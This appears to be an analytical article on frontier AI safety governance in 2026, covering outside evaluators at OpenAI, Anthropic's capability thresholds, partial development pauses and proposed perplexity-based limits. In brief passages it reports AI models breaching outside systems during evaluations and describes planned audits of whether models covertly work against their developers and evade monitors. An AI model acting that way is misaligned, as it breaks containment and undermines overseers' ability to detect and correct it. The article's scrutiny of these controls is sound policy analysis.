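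In August, Anthropic claimed that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own report of models breaching outside systems during evaluations. It could be reasonable if limited to Anthropic's internal use of its models, for which the Risk Report describes monitoring after the fact and classifiers that can block actions.

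### Outside checks

So far, most of the evidence that the controls work comes from the companies that built them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Some planned work bears directly on whether controls are enough. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a team of six from Apollo that will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions. The team will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether demanding tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement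 learning run, including behaviour that OpenAI's monitors may have missed.

Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise, and three former OpenAI safety researchers regard it as a retreat. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. thezvi adds that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

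OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. They may well find weaknesses in particular monitors, but they are less likely to discover that staff ignored an alert. This matters because OpenAI has admitted it could have responded earlier to the July incident.

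Google promises less. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI researcher, notes that the framework provides for outside experts "as needed" but doesn't say what information they would receive, who inside Google can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The analysis also finds it unclear which tests would show that a model had reached Google's level for stealth and situational awareness.

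### Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold

Controls tied to a threshold are no use if the developer recognises too late that a model has crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the company's then-current AI research thresholds, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. But it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

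The rewritten policy took effect two weeks later and has a single, higher AI research threshold. Anthropic's concern at the old level was sabotage, which the separate threshold for misaligned systems now covers. Still, Anthropic no longer has to decide whether its models can do entry-level research, which it was finding hard to do.

Anthropic had hoped that thresholds would help persuade other companies and governments to act at the same moment, but it acknowledges that its models approached thresholds without clearly passing them. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle the question in biology, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Although Anthropic can respond to this uncertainty by applying its own safeguards early, it has found it much harder to convince others with uncertain evidence.

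On 22 September, the Anthropic system card for Claude Opus 5.5 judged the model "far from substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. It found no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and said external testing was consistent with this. By November, the company was telling potential investors it might soon reach the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The company also disclosed that it hadn't always recognised significant acceleration immediately and might not recognise it in time in future.

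METR's estimate from the same month, that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as in October 2025 and that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, shows how hard the judgement is. If a is the measured pace, the pace without the AI-driven part of the increase is 1 + 0.2(a − 1), so the ratio to compare with Anthropic's doubling is:

a / (1 + 0.2(a − 1))

The ratio is about 1.6 for the central estimate of 1.9. It is about 1.4 at the low end of METR's confidence interval (1.5) and about 2.1 at the high end (2.8). So the evidence fits both a model well below the threshold and one just past it. The true ratios are probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in October 2025. The 80% share is also very uncertain.

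The doubling test also covers at least three generations of models. If Anthropic waited to measure the whole trend, models with the dangerous ability could already have helped build their successors. Its policy allows it to act sooner if it expects a doubling, but Anthropic would have to forecast the doubling, and it says it has been slow to notice acceleration in the past.

Data filtering avoids part of this problem because a developer can apply it to every model from the start, without first proving that any of them is dangerous. This is an advantage in biology, but in AI research developers would give up the capability's benefits years before a model became dangerous, assuming anyone could find a suitable filter.

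Anthropic's decision to drop its general commitment to pause adds to the difficulty. Critics such as the policy advocate Nathan Calvin object to the change and to a separate Anthropic compliance framework, which Calvin says contains nothing binding on internal deployments. thezvi reports that Amodei replied by pointing to decisions that had hurt the company, including delaying Mythos, filtering biology aggressively and supporting export controls. Anthropic also clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and it then delayed a model without being obliged to. But outsiders can't count on it to do so again, especially with a competitor close behind.

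### Halting development

The pauses of 2026 show that a developer can stop some of its work for weeks. They were all partial, and Axios observed in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its isolation and monitoring, so the pause helped it build controls rather than replacing them. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, which let that work resume before other research.

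A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, and InfoCom reports its complaint that it had to accept a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. Amodei calls six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. A pause also sacrifices more progress as research speeds up. At 1.9 times the pace of a year earlier, a company that stops for six weeks loses as much progress as it would have made in 11 weeks then.

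Anthropic is trying a more limited halt on AI research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. It can still use the model for security, alignment and safety work once the model is cleared for internal use. The halt briefly gives some of the protection of capability removal without changing the weights. It slows progress rather than stopping it, because older models can continue the research.

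Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a developer finished a significantly better model every 60 days, a 14-day wait would take up about a quarter of the interval. A 60-day wait would take up all of it, so each model's immediate successor would be finished before the model could work on it. A company with a lead of a few months could lose much of it by waiting alone, which helps explain why Amodei wants the rule to apply to everyone. He also proposes letting regulators block training and internal use, as well as commercial releases.

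A halt also needs a trigger, unless the developer has to justify each stage before it starts. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The people who want to proceed would then have to justify doing so, and a lack of proof that a threshold had been crossed would not be enough. But OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI systems gain new and complex behaviour at each level of capability and are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

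OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide limits on capability would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It comes from the average loss L that developers reduce in pretraining:

perplexity = eᴸ

A model that gave every correct next token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower values mean better prediction. РБК-Україна reports that OpenAI considers perplexity the closest approximation to a model's "IQ" and would combine it with other tests.

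It would be a poor trigger for AI research by itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, which could matter a great deal in research. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI has left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.
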